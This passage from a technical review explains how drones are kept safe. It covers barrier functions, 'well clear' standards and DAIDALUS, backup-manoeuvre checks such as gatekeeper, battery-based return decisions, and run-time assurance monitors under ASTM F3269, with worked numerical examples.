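|---|---|---|
| 100 m | 60 m | up to 2.5 m/s² |
| 80 m | 40 m | none; the drone may hold its speed |
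| 60 m | 20 m | must brake at 2.5 m/s² or more |
| 40 m | 0 m | must brake at the full 5 m/s² |

A larger γ lets the drone keep its speed for longer and then makes it brake harder. With γ = 1, it could still hold 20 m/s at 60 m. The edge of the safe set is at 40 m in both cases, but braking later and harder leaves less time to correct an error.

The guarantee holds only if the drone can always satisfy the inequality with the control it has, and that depends on the choice of h. Suppose a designer turned the fixed limit into h = d − 50. Then dh/dt = −v, which does not contain the acceleration. A drone 50 m from the wall at 20 m/s would have to satisfy −20 ≥ 0, which braking cannot achieve at that instant. The function h = d − v²/(2a) works because it includes the limit on braking.

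For a real aircraft, the hard part is finding an h that respects its control limits. Singletary and colleagues found one by computing the set from a backup manoeuvre, and tested the result on a modified F-16.

### "Well clear" as a criterion in regulation

Aviation law has long required pilots to keep "well clear" of other traffic, a state-dependent criterion that has no numbers and that pilots judge by eye. Riedel (2025) explains in *A Review of Detect and Avoid Standards for Unmanned Aircraft Systems* that a drone has no pilot on board to make that judgement, so the standards for detect-and-avoid systems replace it with defined volumes of airspace. These are larger than the near-collision volume because a drone should normally resolve a conflict long before it needs a last-second manoeuvre.

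For larger drones, Muñoz, Narkawicz and colleagues, in *DAIDALUS*, give the definition as a formula. Two aircraft are no longer well clear if their heights differ by 450 ft (137 m) or less and at least one of two horizontal conditions holds. Either the horizontal distance r is at most D = 4,000 ft (1,219 m), or the aircraft are on course to pass within D of each other and the "modified tau" is between 0 and 35 seconds. For converging aircraft,

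τ_mod = (r² − D²)/(r c)

where c is the speed at which r is shrinking. This is the kind of reduced time that TCAS uses. The boundary moves outwards as the closing speed rises. For two aircraft meeting head-on it lies at about 2.4 km when they close at 50 m/s and 3.9 km at 100 m/s, while two aircraft flying side by side can be 1.3 km apart and still be well clear.

The standards differ in both size and shape:

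| Standard | Horizontal | Vertical | Time condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| RTCA DO-365C, larger drones | 4,000 ft (1,219 m) | 450 ft (137 m) | 35 s |
| EUROCAE ED-271 (2022), larger drones | 3,038 ft (926 m) | 500 ft (152 m) | varies with altitude, as in TCAS |
| ASTM F3442 (2023), smaller drones | 2,000 ft (610 m) | 250 ft (76 m) | none |

The DO-365C values apply to en-route encounters with aircraft that broadcast their position, and the ED-271 values apply to intruders that do not report a collision avoidance system. Riedel notes that using 35 seconds at every altitude keeps the American algorithm simple but may cause more unnecessary alerts. Both standards for larger drones have since changed. sUAS News' *ED-271A Minimum Aviation System Performance Standards for Detect and Avoid Traffic* (2024) describes a revision that extends the European standard to all classes of airspace and updates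 its alerting requirements. Unmanned Airspace reports that the FAA's February 2026 order incorporates an amended DO-365C.

The definition for smaller drones is a fixed limit because, as Riedel explains, these drones fly slowly enough that a time condition would add little. However, the crewed aircraft contributes most of the closing speed. If the example drone approaches a helicopter flying at 50 m/s, the 610 m boundary leaves 8.7 seconds before they meet, compared with 20 seconds for an ultralight with a closing speed of 30 m/s. ASSURE's *Validate sUAS Well Clear Requirements*, a project page from a university research group, notes that the proposed distances often rest on simulations without an avoidance system, and that nobody had yet assessed them together with right-of-way rules, sensor limits and other pilots' reactions.

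### How DAIDALUS applies the definition

An aircraft that is well clear now may be unable to remain so, just as one that is 10 m from a wall may be unable to stop before hitting it. NASA's DAIDALUS software, which RTCA chose as the reference implementation for DO-365, therefore predicts whether the aircraft can remain well clear.

The software first projects both aircraft along straight lines at constant speed and calculates when they will lose and regain well clear. Then, for each possible heading, in steps of one degree by default, it simulates the drone turning at its permitted rate and flying on, and marks the heading if this leads to a violation within the look-ahead time. The marked headings form "conflict bands" that the drone should avoid. The software does the same for ground speed and vertical speed. With several intruders, it combines the bands for each, so the unmarked headings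 are clear of all of them.

If every manoeuvre would violate well clear, DAIDALUS computes manoeuvres that regain it as soon as possible while keeping a smaller minimum separation. A remote pilot can read the bands on a display, and a planner could treat them as constraints.

The definition of well clear affects whether an algorithm like DAIDALUS works at all. DAIDALUS returns a single time interval for each violation, which makes sense only if two aircraft flying straight can lose well clear at most once. NASA researchers checked this and other properties with a computer proof system, and their analysis helped the committee discard two of three proposed definitions. Testing the rejected definitions on typical encounters might never have revealed the problem.

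### Criteria stated as probabilities

All these criteria set exact limits on quantities that the drone can only estimate. In *Towards A Computational Framework for Autonomous Decision-Making in Unmanned Aerial Vehicles*, Sankararaman and Krishnakumar instead calculate the probability that the drone will exceed a limit. They define a margin G as the capability available minus the capability required, treat wind, power demand and the other inputs as probability distributions, and compute P(G < 0) for each future moment of a planned trajectory. In their example of a small octocopter, the probability that the battery is empty passes 80% about 800 seconds ahead. They call it risky to approve a trajectory longer than 800 seconds, although a sensible limit would be far below 80%. They leave the acceptable probability to be chosen according to how serious each kind of failure would be.

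Under a criterion based only on average energy use, a plan would count as equally safe whether its energy estimate was precise or uncertain. The example drone can spend 360 Wh without touching its reserve. Suppose a plan needs 340 Wh on average, with normally distributed errors. If the standard deviation is 10 Wh, the drone will need its reserve on about 2% of such flights. If an uncertain wind forecast doubles the standard deviation, the figure rises to 16%.

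Probabilities also help in choosing a well-clear volume. NASA's *Evaluation of Non-Cooperative DWC with Open-Loop and Closed Loop Simulations* (2019) compares four candidate definitions for encounters with aircraft that do not broadcast their position. One uses 2,000 ft and a 15-second time condition, and another uses 2,200 ft and no time condition. For both, 5% of encounters that break the limit become near collisions if nobody manoeuvres. Across all four candidates, this share ranges from 3.7% to 6.9%.

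Near collisions are only a proxy for collisions. *Estimating See and Be Seen Performance with an Airborne Visual Acquisition Model* (2023) cites estimates that the probability of a near collision becoming a collision is 0.025 for two crewed aircraft, but only 0.0006 to 0.001 for a drone and a crewed aircraft. By these estimates, the same number of near collisions would result in 25 to 40 times fewer collisions when one aircraft is a small drone than when both are crewed.

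ASTM has moved its standard for smaller drones in this direction. Its *Revision of F3442-25 Standard Specification for Detect and Avoid System Performance Requirements* (2025) refers to "new probabilistic definitions" of losing well clear and of the stand-in for a collision. The committee plans to write guidance on how to comply with them. It also has to work out how to compare incident logs from operators who use different stand-ins, a problem that did not arise when everyone used the same fixed volume.

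### Where the criteria fail

A proof that a set is invariant applies to the model, and Hobbs and colleagues warn that the guarantee no longer holds if the real system deviates significantly from it. Suppose the example drone carries a heavy parcel and decelerates at 4 m/s² instead of 5. It needs 60 m to stop from 20 m/s, so if it starts to react at 50 m, as its criterion allows, it hits the wall at about 9 m/s. Engineers usually address this by assuming a range of values and planning for the worst. If they assume a deceleration between 4 and 5 m/s², the drone is safe anywhere in that range, but it has to stay 10 m farther from the wall even when it is flying empty.

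Models of other aircraft can be wrong too. DAIDALUS predicts that traffic will fly straight, but Callari, Kamon and colleagues (2026), in *DAA for an Autonomous Delivery Drone*, note that low-flying aircraft such as patrol helicopters and paramotors turn more often than aircraft cruising at height. According to NASA's guide to the software, DAIDALUS also applies a single wind vector to every aircraft throughout the prediction. That is reasonable at altitude, but gusts around buildings can change within a few metres.

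Sensor error matters more at higher speeds. If the example drone underestimates its speed by 1 m/s, its calculated stopping distance is about 4.5 m too short at 20 m/s, but only about 2.5 m too short at 10 m/s. A fixed margin for sensor error would therefore have the same weakness as the fixed limit. Sensor error also makes it harder to detect conflicts with other aircraft. Rahman, Ellerbroek and Hoekstra modelled position and velocity errors for drones and found that the chance of detecting a conflict falls below 50% when the conflict lies at the end of the look-ahead time. Narkawicz, Muñoz and Dutle describe an extension to deal with such errors in *Sensor Uncertainty Mitigation and Dynamic Well Clear Volumes in DAIDALUS*, and the current version of DAIDALUS accepts standard deviations for each aircraft's position and velocity.

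A perfect model and perfect sensors would not help if h measured the wrong thing. The near-collision volume of 500 by 100 ft may be an example. *Remote ID for separation provision and multi-agent navigation* (2023) traces it to a statistical study of about 4,500 near misses in 1968, based on distances reported by the pilots. It is doubtful that this volume suits a drone with a one-metre wingspan. If it is too large, drones will make unnecessary detours, which may bring them closer to something else.

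### How much margin the errors require

In *Demonstration and Validation of Remote ID Detect and Avoid*, a study for the FAA, Bagnall, Kriz and colleagues examined encounters between two small drones. They measured in-flight reception of Remote ID, the radio signal that most US drones must use to broadcast their position. They then built a sensor model from the data and ran thousands of simulated encounters with DAIDALUS-type logic.

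GPS error counts twice in the separation between two drones because each relies on its own GPS position. With a cheap receiver, which had a vertical error of about 6.7 m, the smallest usable well-clear volume was 167 ft (51 m) horizontally and 50 ft (15 m) vertically. A better receiver reduced this to 113 ft (34 m) and 34 ft (10 m). The near-collision volume for two small drones is 50 ft by 15 ft, so GPS error alone more than doubles the distance the drones must keep with the better receiver and more than triples it with the cheap one.

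A larger volume also requires a longer detection range. With a well-clear radius of 100 ft, the drones achieved a risk ratio of about 4% if they detected each other at 656 ft (200 m). With a radius of 150 ft and the same detection range, the risk ratio rose to 16%, and they needed a range of 984 ft (300 m) to bring it back to 4%. This is probably because a drone with a short-range sensor is often already inside the larger radius, or can no longer avoid entering it, when it detects the intruder.

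Missed messages are harder to cover with a margin. The team set the usable range at the distance where a receiver has a 20% chance of picking up a message, and treated this as an update at least every five seconds. But five seconds is the average interval. If the chances are independent from one second to the next, about a third of five-second periods pass without a message. Two of the example drones meeting head-on would close 200 m (656 ft) in that time, which is the full detection range. These margins also leave out gusts and errors in following the planned path.

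Callari and colleagues at Amazon Prime Air measured how much a drone gains by accounting for the form of its measurement error. Their delivery drone detects aircraft with cameras, which measure direction well and distance poorly. It reliably detects other traffic only within a kilometre, so it could not apply a 35-second criterion even if it were designed to protect that much space. Once it detects a threat, it makes a single sidestep of up to 30 m.

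The simpler of two policies steers the drone directly away from the point where the intruder is expected to pass. The other accounts for error in the estimated distance to the intruder. This error lies along the line of sight, so the intruder's possible positions cluster near a plane that contains both aircraft's directions of flight. The drone therefore moves away at a right angle to this plane.

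Of 10,000 simulated encounters, 980 ended in a collision when the drone did nothing. The simple policy reduced this to 81, a risk ratio of 8.3%, although its own manoeuvres caused 48 of those collisions. The second policy reduced it to 34, a ratio of 3.5%. Both ratios are low partly because hot-air balloons accounted for more than half of the original collisions, and both policies avoided all but one of these. For the other aircraft, the ratios were 19% and 8%. The simulation counted a collision with these aircraft only when they came within 7 m horizontally and 3.5 m vertically of the drone, so the ratios are not comparable with those for ACAS X.

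The second policy's advantage depended on having enough vertical space. When the researchers halved that space to 15 m, the policy's risk ratio rose to 12.7%, compared with 8.8% for the simple policy. The second policy usually climbs or descends, and it kept doing so when there was too little height left for the manoeuvre to work. Callari and colleagues conclude that the drone should choose its direction according to how far it can move each way.

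## Predicting which safe options remain open

A planner can avoid dead ends like the Amazon drone's unfinished climbs by accepting an action only if at least one safe course will still be available afterwards. The planner only has to find one such course and check that the drone can follow it. Finding every safe course would mean computing the whole viability kernel.

### Simulating the way out

The backup-set method that Singletary and colleagues used on the F-16 finds such a course by simulation. The designer supplies a backup manoeuvre, which is a simple action prepared in advance, such as braking to a hover. The designer also supplies a backup set, a small set of safe states that the drone stays in as long as it follows the manoeuvre. For a multirotor, the set could consist of states in which it hovers clear of all obstacles.

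Let x_b(θ) be the state the drone would reach after θ seconds of the backup manoeuvre, starting from its current state x. As before, h is the margin to the safety limits. A second function, h_b, is zero or positive inside the backup set and negative outside it. The method computes

h_I(x) = min { h_b(x_b(T)), min over θ from 0 to T of h(x_b(θ)) }

The first term indicates whether the manoeuvre ends in the backup set, and the second is the smallest margin during the manoeuvre. The state passes if h_I is zero or more.

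Suppose the example drone is 60 m from a wall and approaching at 20 m/s. In the simulation it flies 10 m before it starts to brake and another 40 m while braking, so it stops after 4.5 seconds with 10 m to spare, and the state passes. From 45 m it would hit the wall, so this state fails. The stopping formula gives the same answers, but the simulation also works for aircraft whose motion is too complicated for a formula.

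The states that pass form a control-invariant set. To see why, suppose the drone is in such a state and starts the backup manoeuvre. One second later, the computer runs the simulation again. All but the last second of the new simulation repeats the old one, which found no violation. During that last second the drone is in the backup set, where it stays, so the new state also passes. The same argument applies at every later moment. The planner can choose any action inside the control-invariant set, provided the drone switches to the backup manoeuvre before leaving the set.

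The horizon T affects how cautious the method is. With T = 3 seconds, the example drone would still be moving at 7.5 m/s when the simulation ended, so the state would fail however far away the wall was. This is needlessly restrictive but safe. By contrast, the two-second look-ahead in the earlier wall example had no condition on the drone's final state, so it passed a state that led to a crash.

When a drone has to respect several limits at once, the designer can define h as the smallest of the margins, so a single manoeuvre has to satisfy all of them. To avoid collisions between two drones, Llanes, Abate and Coogan compute all the states the drones could reach under the backup manoeuvre, instead of a single path.

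### Committing to a plan only after checking it

Many planners use predictive control, in which the computer optimises a path over a limited period, the drone flies the first part, and the computer then optimises again. Finding an acceptable path now does not guarantee that there will be one at the next step, because the drone may be heading for a dead end just beyond the planning period. Engineers therefore want recursive feasibility, which means that an acceptable solution at one step guarantees another at the next. They can achieve this by requiring every plan to end in a backup set, because the drone can then always follow the rest of the old plan and stay in that set.

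Agrawal, Chen and Panagou (2022), in *gatekeeper*, built a program that keeps this old plan ready for use. It sits between the planner and the flight controller and works as follows:

1. It takes the path the planner proposes and simulates the drone following it for a while, then switching to the backup manoeuvre.
2. It accepts the simulated path if the drone stays in space it knows to be free and ends in the backup set.
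3. It tries up to ten switching times, starting with the latest, and commits to the first path that passes.
4. If no path passes, the drone keeps following the path it committed to earlier, which ends with its own backup manoeuvre.

The safety proof is by induction. The first committed path is safe because the program has checked it. Each later path is either newly checked or the same as the previous one, so the drone always has a safe path to follow, even though each check covers a limited time. If the planner is late or finds no new path, the drone may make less progress, but it stays safe.

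The proof assumes that the drone starts with a valid path and that any place the sensors classify as free for a given time will be free at that time.

Agrawal and colleagues tested the program in a simulation of a helicopter tracing the edge of a wildfire for 50 minutes. The helicopter had to stay about 100 m from the fire and fly at 15 m/s. It could detect the fire only within 1 km, and its only other information was that the fire spread at no more than 8 km/h. The backup manoeuvre was to fly directly away from the fire.

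| Method | Mean distance from fire | Mean speed | Median computing time | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planner alone | 98 m | 15.1 m/s | 27 ms | Flew up to 32 m into the fire |
| FASTER, a predictive planner with safety constraints | 101 m | 12.6 m/s | 79 ms | Stayed out of the fire but became trapped in a pocket |
| Filter that blends in the backup manoeuvre | 240 m | 10.1 m/s | 0.9 ms | Safe but slow |
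| gatekeeper | 108 m | 14.9 m/s | 3.4 ms | Safe |

FASTER flew into the pocket because its plans covered only a limited time and did not have to end somewhere the helicopter could remain safe. gatekeeper stayed out because it could not find a verified route back. The blending filter has the shortest computing time per run in the table, but it ran 20 times as often as gatekeeper, so it needed about five times as much computing overall.

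*The Planner Ensemble and Trajectory Executive* describes an earlier system that applied a similar idea to a real helicopter. A simple program chooses among paths from several planners and ensures that an emergency manoeuvre is always available. In more than six months of flight tests at up to 56 m/s, the helicopter avoided unmapped mountains and no-fly zones that appeared mid-flight.

### Inevitable collision states

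Moving obstacles make it harder to tell whether a way out exists. In robotics, an inevitable collision state is one from which every course the robot could take eventually ends in a collision. Fraichard (2007), in *A Short Paper about Motion Safety*, says that to avoid such states, a robot has to consider its own dynamics and the future motion of other objects, and look ahead over an unlimited period of time.

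If an object approaches at speed w along the robot's path, and the robot cannot leave that path, it has to brake and then reverse until it is moving away as fast as the object approaches. Fraichard shows that this takes a distance of (v + w)²/(2a), where v is the robot's speed and a its greatest acceleration. At 20 m/s, ignoring reaction time, the example drone needs 40 m to avoid a fixed wall but 90 m to avoid an object approaching at 10 m/s.

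Suppose the object is 85 m away. After four seconds of full braking, the drone has stopped and the object is still 5 m away, so a check that ended there would class the state as safe. But the object hits the drone about 0.6 seconds later, even if the drone immediately starts to reverse. Looking ahead until the robot has stopped is enough for fixed obstacles, but a collision with a moving obstacle may occur after any look-ahead limit the designer chooses, unless the plan ends somewhere the robot can stay safe.

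Fraichard found that the collision avoidance methods used on several museum guide robots and an automated wheelchair each failed at least one of these requirements. The robots had still worked in crowds without noticeable collision problems, but he conjectured that this was only because people got out of their way. A drone's flight record could similarly mislead engineers if nearby pilots do most of the avoiding.

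Researchers have responded by narrowing the guarantee. *Towards Provably Not-at-Fault Control of Autonomous Robots in Arbitrary Dynamic Environments* (2019) separates prediction from response and guarantees only that the robot responds correctly to what it predicts others will do. *Provably Safe Navigation for Mobile Robots with Limited Field-of-Views in Dynamic Environments* guarantees only that the robot will be at rest if a collision happens. That is useful for a slow robot among pedestrians, but a hovering drone is still a serious hazard to a helicopter that flies into it.

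Engineers can instead assume that others will move in the worst way they could. *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (2026) describes a value function that can include such adversarial motion. But assuming more aggressive motion leaves fewer acceptable courses. When Agrawal and colleagues doubled the fire's assumed top speed to 16 km/h, the helicopter kept 37% farther from the fire on average and flew 19% slower. They warn that if a quadrotor had to assume everything around it might move, it might quickly have no space left that it could count as safe.

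### When to turn back

The same reasoning applies to energy. Suppose the example drone is 9 km from home. In still air, the flight back takes 450 seconds at 800 W, which uses 100 Wh, so the drone needs 140 Wh including its 40 Wh reserve. If a headwind cuts its ground speed to 12 m/s, the flight takes 750 seconds and the requirement rises to 207 Wh. The drone can also fly to a landing site 3 km away at a ground speed of 20 m/s.

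Now suppose a fixed rule sends the drone home when 30% of its charge is left, which is 120 Wh:

| Option | Energy needed, with reserve | Margin at 120 Wh |
|---|---|---|
| Home, still air | 140 Wh | −20 Wh |
| Home, headwind | 207 Wh | −87 Wh |
| Landing site | 73 Wh | +47 Wh |

The rule acts too late in both cases. In still air the drone gets home but uses half its reserve. In the headwind it runs out of energy about 2.5 km short. The drone can still use the landing site, and this will remain true for another three and a half minutes if it stays about 3 km from the site.

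Raising the threshold to 52% would cover this headwind but would make the drone turn back unnecessarily early in still air. It would also make the drone turn back too late from 15 km out, where the same headwind raises the energy required to 318 Wh. PX4's optional flight-time rule avoids both problems but considers only one destination. A planner can run the calculation for every landing site and keep flying as long as at least one is reachable. Each flight to a site is then a backup manoeuvre, and being on the ground there is the backup set.

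Uncertain wind complicates the calculation because a headwind increases the energy needed by more than an equal tailwind reduces it. Suppose the forecast gives equal chances of still air and an 8 m/s headwind. The average headwind is 4 m/s, at which the drone would need 165 Wh to get home. If it turned back with that much and met the 8 m/s headwind, it would use its entire reserve and run out about 90 m from home. The planner therefore has to compute the energy needed for each possible wind and decide how much risk to accept, as Sankararaman and Krishnakumar do with their probability distributions.

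In *Enabling Safety for Aerial Robots*, Naveed, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) describe eware, a version of gatekeeper for batteries, which they have tested on a real quadrotor. Eware simulates the drone following its mission for a while and then returning to its charging station, and accepts the plan only if the battery lasts the whole simulated flight.

In *Autonomy Architectures for Safe Planning in Unknown Environments Under Budget Constraints*, Cherenson, Agrawal and Panagou (2025) extend the method to anything a drone uses up and can renew at certain places. They simulated a fixed-wing drone without satellite navigation, whose position error grows as it flies and resets when it sees a landmark. To find backup routes quickly, their program grows trees of efficient paths outwards from each landmark. The drone can then join a nearby branch and follow it back to the landmark. They prove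 that if the drone starts with a valid plan, it never exceeds its error budget.

### Keeping the mission feasible

A drone can stay safe and still fail its mission. Suppose the example drone is 9 km from home with 250 Wh left, and the planner is considering another delivery 2 km farther out. In still air, the extra stop and the flight home would require 184 Wh, including the reserve. With an 8 m/s wind blowing away from home, they would require 260 Wh, so the drone could not make the delivery and get home with its reserve intact. A check of the flight to the customer alone would miss this problem, because the tailwind makes that leg quick. The drone might still be able to land safely elsewhere, but somebody would have to collect it.

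A planner can track which goals the drone can still achieve as well as where it can land. Nagarajan and colleagues propose one way to score plans, which is to favour those with more reachable landing sites. A count can mislead, though, because one site that stays open for ten minutes may be more useful than two that close within a minute.

Tsai and Hariri (2026), in *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving*, tested a mission-level check on simulated road vehicles. Each car had to pass certain checkpoints, stay out of restricted areas and reach its goal within a fuel budget. They introduced faults into the planner's commands so that it skipped checkpoints, entered restricted areas or wasted fuel. Before the car carried out a command, a monitor simulated its effects several steps ahead and rejected the command if it led to danger or made the mission impossible. When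 a command was rejected, the car kept to its lane and slowed down.

Over 108 runs, the new check raised the mission success rate from 44% to 73%, with an uncertainty of eight or nine percentage points on each figure. Entries into restricted areas fell from 31% to 15%. With two established methods that looked only for immediate driving dangers, the mission success rates were 40% and 44%. These methods detected none of the mission faults, which they were not designed to find. The new check took 0.08 ms per step. In a smaller test of 36 runs with a learned driving policy, it raised the success rate from 28% to 75%.

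Applying the mission rules to predicted states helped more than applying them only to the car's current state. A monitor that checked only the current state detected faults in 41% of runs but did not improve the success rate, because it usually intervened too late. Looking one step ahead gave a success rate of 52%, two steps gave 54%, and four steps gave 72%. Longer predictions added almost nothing.

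The mission still failed in 30 runs. The monitor had triggered the fallback in all 30, and 24 involved a breach of the driving-safety limits. The monitor simulated each proposed command but not the fallback, so it could replace a bad command with something no better. This omission could be more serious on a drone, which keeps using energy even if it slows down and waits. gatekeeper avoids the problem by checking the backup manoeuvre before the drone needs it.

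### Options the check overlooks

A check that covers only a few backup manoeuvres will reject some states from which the drone could escape in another way. Suppose the example drone is 45 m from a narrow pole at 20 m/s. It needs 50 m to stop, so a check based on braking rejects the state. But if the drone can also accelerate sideways at 5 m/s², it can move 5 m to one side within 38 m of forward travel, including the distance covered during its reaction time. Designers can add sidesteps to the check, but each added manoeuvre increases computing time and needs its own evidence that it works.

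The timing of the manoeuvre matters too. Kim, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Backup-Based Safety Filters*, simulated a robot in a narrow hallway with a side pocket where it could hide from a moving obstacle that filled the hallway's width. Two methods checked whether the robot could retreat to safety immediately or after one 0.1-second update. They sent it back to the pocket whenever the obstacle approached, and it never reached its goal. The gatekeeper method checked up to 10 seconds ahead, so it could also accept a plan in which the robot carried on and reached safety later. With this method, the robot hid once, then left the pocket and reached the goal.

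The researchers work in the group that developed gatekeeper, and the results are averages over only five trials. gatekeeper's advantage also carries a risk. If a retreat would fail now but succeed in six seconds, the robot depends on its prediction of how the obstacle will move until then. If the obstacle speeds up during that time, the robot may have no retreat that it has checked.

Testing more switching times takes longer, but the computer can test them all at once. Testing them in parallel cut gatekeeper's average computing time in the hallway from 10.9 to 1.3 ms.

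### Options that fail together

Having several options helps less if one event can remove them all. Suppose each of two landing sites has a 10% chance of being blocked. If the causes are independent, there is a 1% chance that both will be blocked. If the same storm would block both, the chance is 10%. An error in the drone's measurements can also affect every option at once. In the battery example, if the gauge reads 120 Wh but only 70 Wh remains, the drone can reach neither home nor the landing site with its reserve intact.

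Safe options that depend on the same conditions can be lost together, so a planner should consider more than how many it has. It should favour options that depend on different conditions, such as landing sites in different directions from the drone. It also has to consider other users, since two drones may each have enough energy to reach the same charging station when only one can use it. Naveed and colleagues extended eware to keep a minimum time between visits to a shared station and to call drones back early if their visits would conflict. They demonstrated it with three quadrotors.

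### When caution blocks the mission

Agrawal and colleagues also flew a real quadrotor through obstacles that it had to map as it went. The drone was 0.3 m wide, but gatekeeper rejected a path through a 0.45 m gap because allowances for map resolution and path-following errors raised the required width to 0.58 m. Each time gatekeeper rejected a path, the drone stopped and turned to look around, while the software placed a virtual obstacle on that path to make the planner try another. This happened nine times before the drone reached its goal.

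Such margins can also trap a drone. If the check allows just enough room for errors on the current path, the drone may come to a hover so close to an obstacle that every new path fails the check. gatekeeper therefore requires more clearance at the end of each path than the safety proof needs, so that the drone has enough room to set off again.

In 15 simulated obstacle courses, the researchers compared gatekeeper with a safety filter that used predictive control. Neither allowed a collision, but gatekeeper reached the goal in 13 courses and the other filter in 10. The median computing time for gatekeeper was usually about a tenth of the other filter's. In the five easiest courses, gatekeeper was slower, averaging 0.61 m/s to the other filter's 0.86 m/s, but in the five hardest it was faster, at 0.71 m/s to 0.51 m/s.

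A drone can also estimate the cost of caution during a flight. Agrawal and Panagou (2025), in *Online Safety under Multiple Constraints and Input Bounds using gatekeeper*, start from the fact that the committed path matches the planner's path until the switching time. All the cost of departing from the plan therefore comes after the switch. If L is the cost per second of that departure, the committed path is worse than the best safe path by at most

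∫ L dt, from the switching time to the end of the planner's path

If every second off the plan counts as 1, a 120-second path with a switch after 90 seconds has a bound of 30. The drone can compute the bound at each step, and an operator could treat a rising value as a warning that the mission is stalling. The bound compares the path only with others that end in the same backup set, so it does not measure the gain from choosing a better backup set.

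## Monitors that can overrule the planner

Checks like gatekeeper's are one form of run-time assurance, in which a trusted monitor watches an untrusted function in flight and overrules it when needed. The untrusted function may be an adaptive planner, a neural network or a human pilot. With such a monitor on board, engineers have to show that it catches unsafe actions in time and that whatever takes over is safe, rather than that the planner always proposes safe actions. This is usually easier, because the monitor does not have to handle much of what makes a planner complicated, such as delivery times and energy use. Hobbs and colleagues point out that engineers also do not have to repeat this work each time the planner changes.

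### From Simplex to ASTM F3269

Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues, in *ASTM F3269*, trace the idea to the Simplex architecture, which Seto and colleagues proposed in 1998 for safely upgrading control software during operation. A Simplex system pairs a high-performance controller that is too complicated to verify fully with a simple, thoroughly verified one. The high-performance controller flies the aircraft until it is about to leave the region in which the simple controller could still save it, and then the simple controller takes over. In 2001 Lui Sha described this as using simplicity to control complexity. Researchers at the US Air Force Research Laboratory called the approach "run time assurance" in a 2013 study, and later researchers added more monitors and recovery functions.

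ASTM turned the idea into a standard, F3269, in 2017 and revised it in 2021. ASTM also published a marked-up comparison of the two editions as *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Flight Behavior of Unmanned Aircraft* (2021). The 2021 edition also covers crewed aircraft and is meant to let companies upgrade the untrusted function after approval with few changes to the approval. In March 2026 ASTM's catalogue still listed that edition as active, under the broader title *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021).

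### The parts of the system

The standard divides the trusted side into an input manager, a safety monitor, a switch and one or more recovery functions. The input manager checks the sensor data before any other trusted part uses them, for instance by comparing independent measurements. If the satellite receiver reports a 200 m jump in position in one second while the airspeed sensor reads 20 m/s, at least one of the readings is wrong.

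The safety monitor uses the checked data to evaluate the drone's behaviour, the planner's commands or both. When it detects a problem, it selects a recovery function to carry out the backup manoeuvre. The switch, which passes on commands from only one source at a time, then connects that function to the flight controls in place of the planner. After the manoeuvre, the monitor may return control to the planner, or the recovery function may keep control until the drone has landed. A person can serve as the recovery function, as safety pilots do in most flight tests.

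Nagarajan and colleagues say the trusted parts need the same level of assurance that aviation practice would otherwise require for the function they guard. If the planner's job is critical to safety, the monitor must meet the strictest requirements, even though the planner does not have to.

The designers also have to show that, for every condition in which the planner may operate, they have a monitor that would detect its misbehaviour and a recovery function that would work. For example, a recovery function that uses satellite navigation to hover would not work in a street where tall buildings block the signals. The designers can either add another way of landing there or prevent the planner from sending the drone into that street.

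### When the monitor has to act

The standard distinguishes the predefined bound, which the aircraft must never cross, from the trigger threshold, at which the monitor acts. The gap between them has to be large enough for the aircraft to recover without crossing the bound. The 2017 edition calculates how long this takes by adding up the time needed for the system to process its inputs, the monitor and switch to decide, the recovery function to start and the aircraft to complete the manoeuvre.

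Suppose the example drone takes 0.2 seconds to process the sensor data and 0.1 seconds to decide, in addition to its 0.5-second reaction time. It then flies for 0.8 seconds before it begins to slow down. At 20 m/s it covers 16 m in that time and another 40 m while braking, so the threshold has to be at least 56 m from the wall. If the engineers left out the 0.3 seconds for processing and deciding and set the threshold at 50 m, the drone would hit the wall at about 8 m/s even though every part worked as designed. At 10 m/s a threshold of 18 m is enough, and the standard allows thresholds that change with the aircraft's state. A further buffer protects against errors in these figures but causes more unnecessary interventions.

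### Switching, correcting and blending

A Simplex system leaves the planner's command alone until the threshold and then replaces it completely. Hobbs and colleagues also describe filters that correct the command. At each moment the filter chooses the command u that minimises

|u − u_p|²

where u_p is the planner's command, among all commands that satisfy the control barrier condition. The result is the safe command nearest to what the planner wanted, and if the planner's command is already safe, the filter leaves it unchanged.

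The filter that Singletary and colleagues flew on the F-16 blends two commands instead:

u = (1 − λ) u_p + λ u_b, with λ = e^(−βh)

Here u_b is the backup manoeuvre's command and h is the margin left if the aircraft starts that manoeuvre now. With β = 0.1 per metre, the backup's share is 5% at a margin of 30 m, 37% at 10 m and 100% at zero.

The three methods act differently on the example drone when it approaches a wall at 20 m/s and the planner commands it to hold that speed. The table assumes zero reaction time and uses γ = 0.5 per second for the barrier condition, as before.

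| Distance to wall | Margin | Braking with switching | Braking with nearest safe command | Braking with blending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 m | 30 m | none | 1.25 m/s² | 0.25 m/s² |
| 50 m | 10 m | none | 3.75 m/s² | 1.8 m/s² |
| 40 m | 0 m | 5 m/s² | 5 m/s² | 5 m/s² |

Switching gives the planner the most freedom and is the easiest to check, but the change is abrupt. The correcting filter acts smoothly, but it must solve an optimisation problem at every step and calculate how h changes with the state. The second task takes a lot of computation for an aircraft whose safe set comes from simulating a backup manoeuvre. Singletary and colleagues chose blending because it avoids this calculation.

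However, blending also changes commands that were already safe. If the planner had commanded 2 m/s² of braking at a margin of 30 m, the correcting filter would have left the command unchanged, while the blend would have increased the braking slightly. The blending filter in the wildfire simulation was similarly cautious.

Blending two sensible commands can also produce a poor one. Suppose the planner steers left around a pole and the backup manoeuvre steers right, with equal sideways acceleration. At a margin of about 7 m, each command has a 50% share, so the sideways accelerations cancel and the drone flies straight at the pole. The guarantee still holds in principle, because the backup has full control by the time the margin reaches zero, but the drone follows a path that neither controller would have produced alone.

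### Ground collision avoidance on fighters

The switching system with the longest operational record, the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), monitors human pilots. It repeatedly predicts the path the aircraft would follow if it began to recover immediately. When that path, with a buffer, meets the terrain, the system rolls the wings level and pulls up at 5 g until the aircraft is clear.

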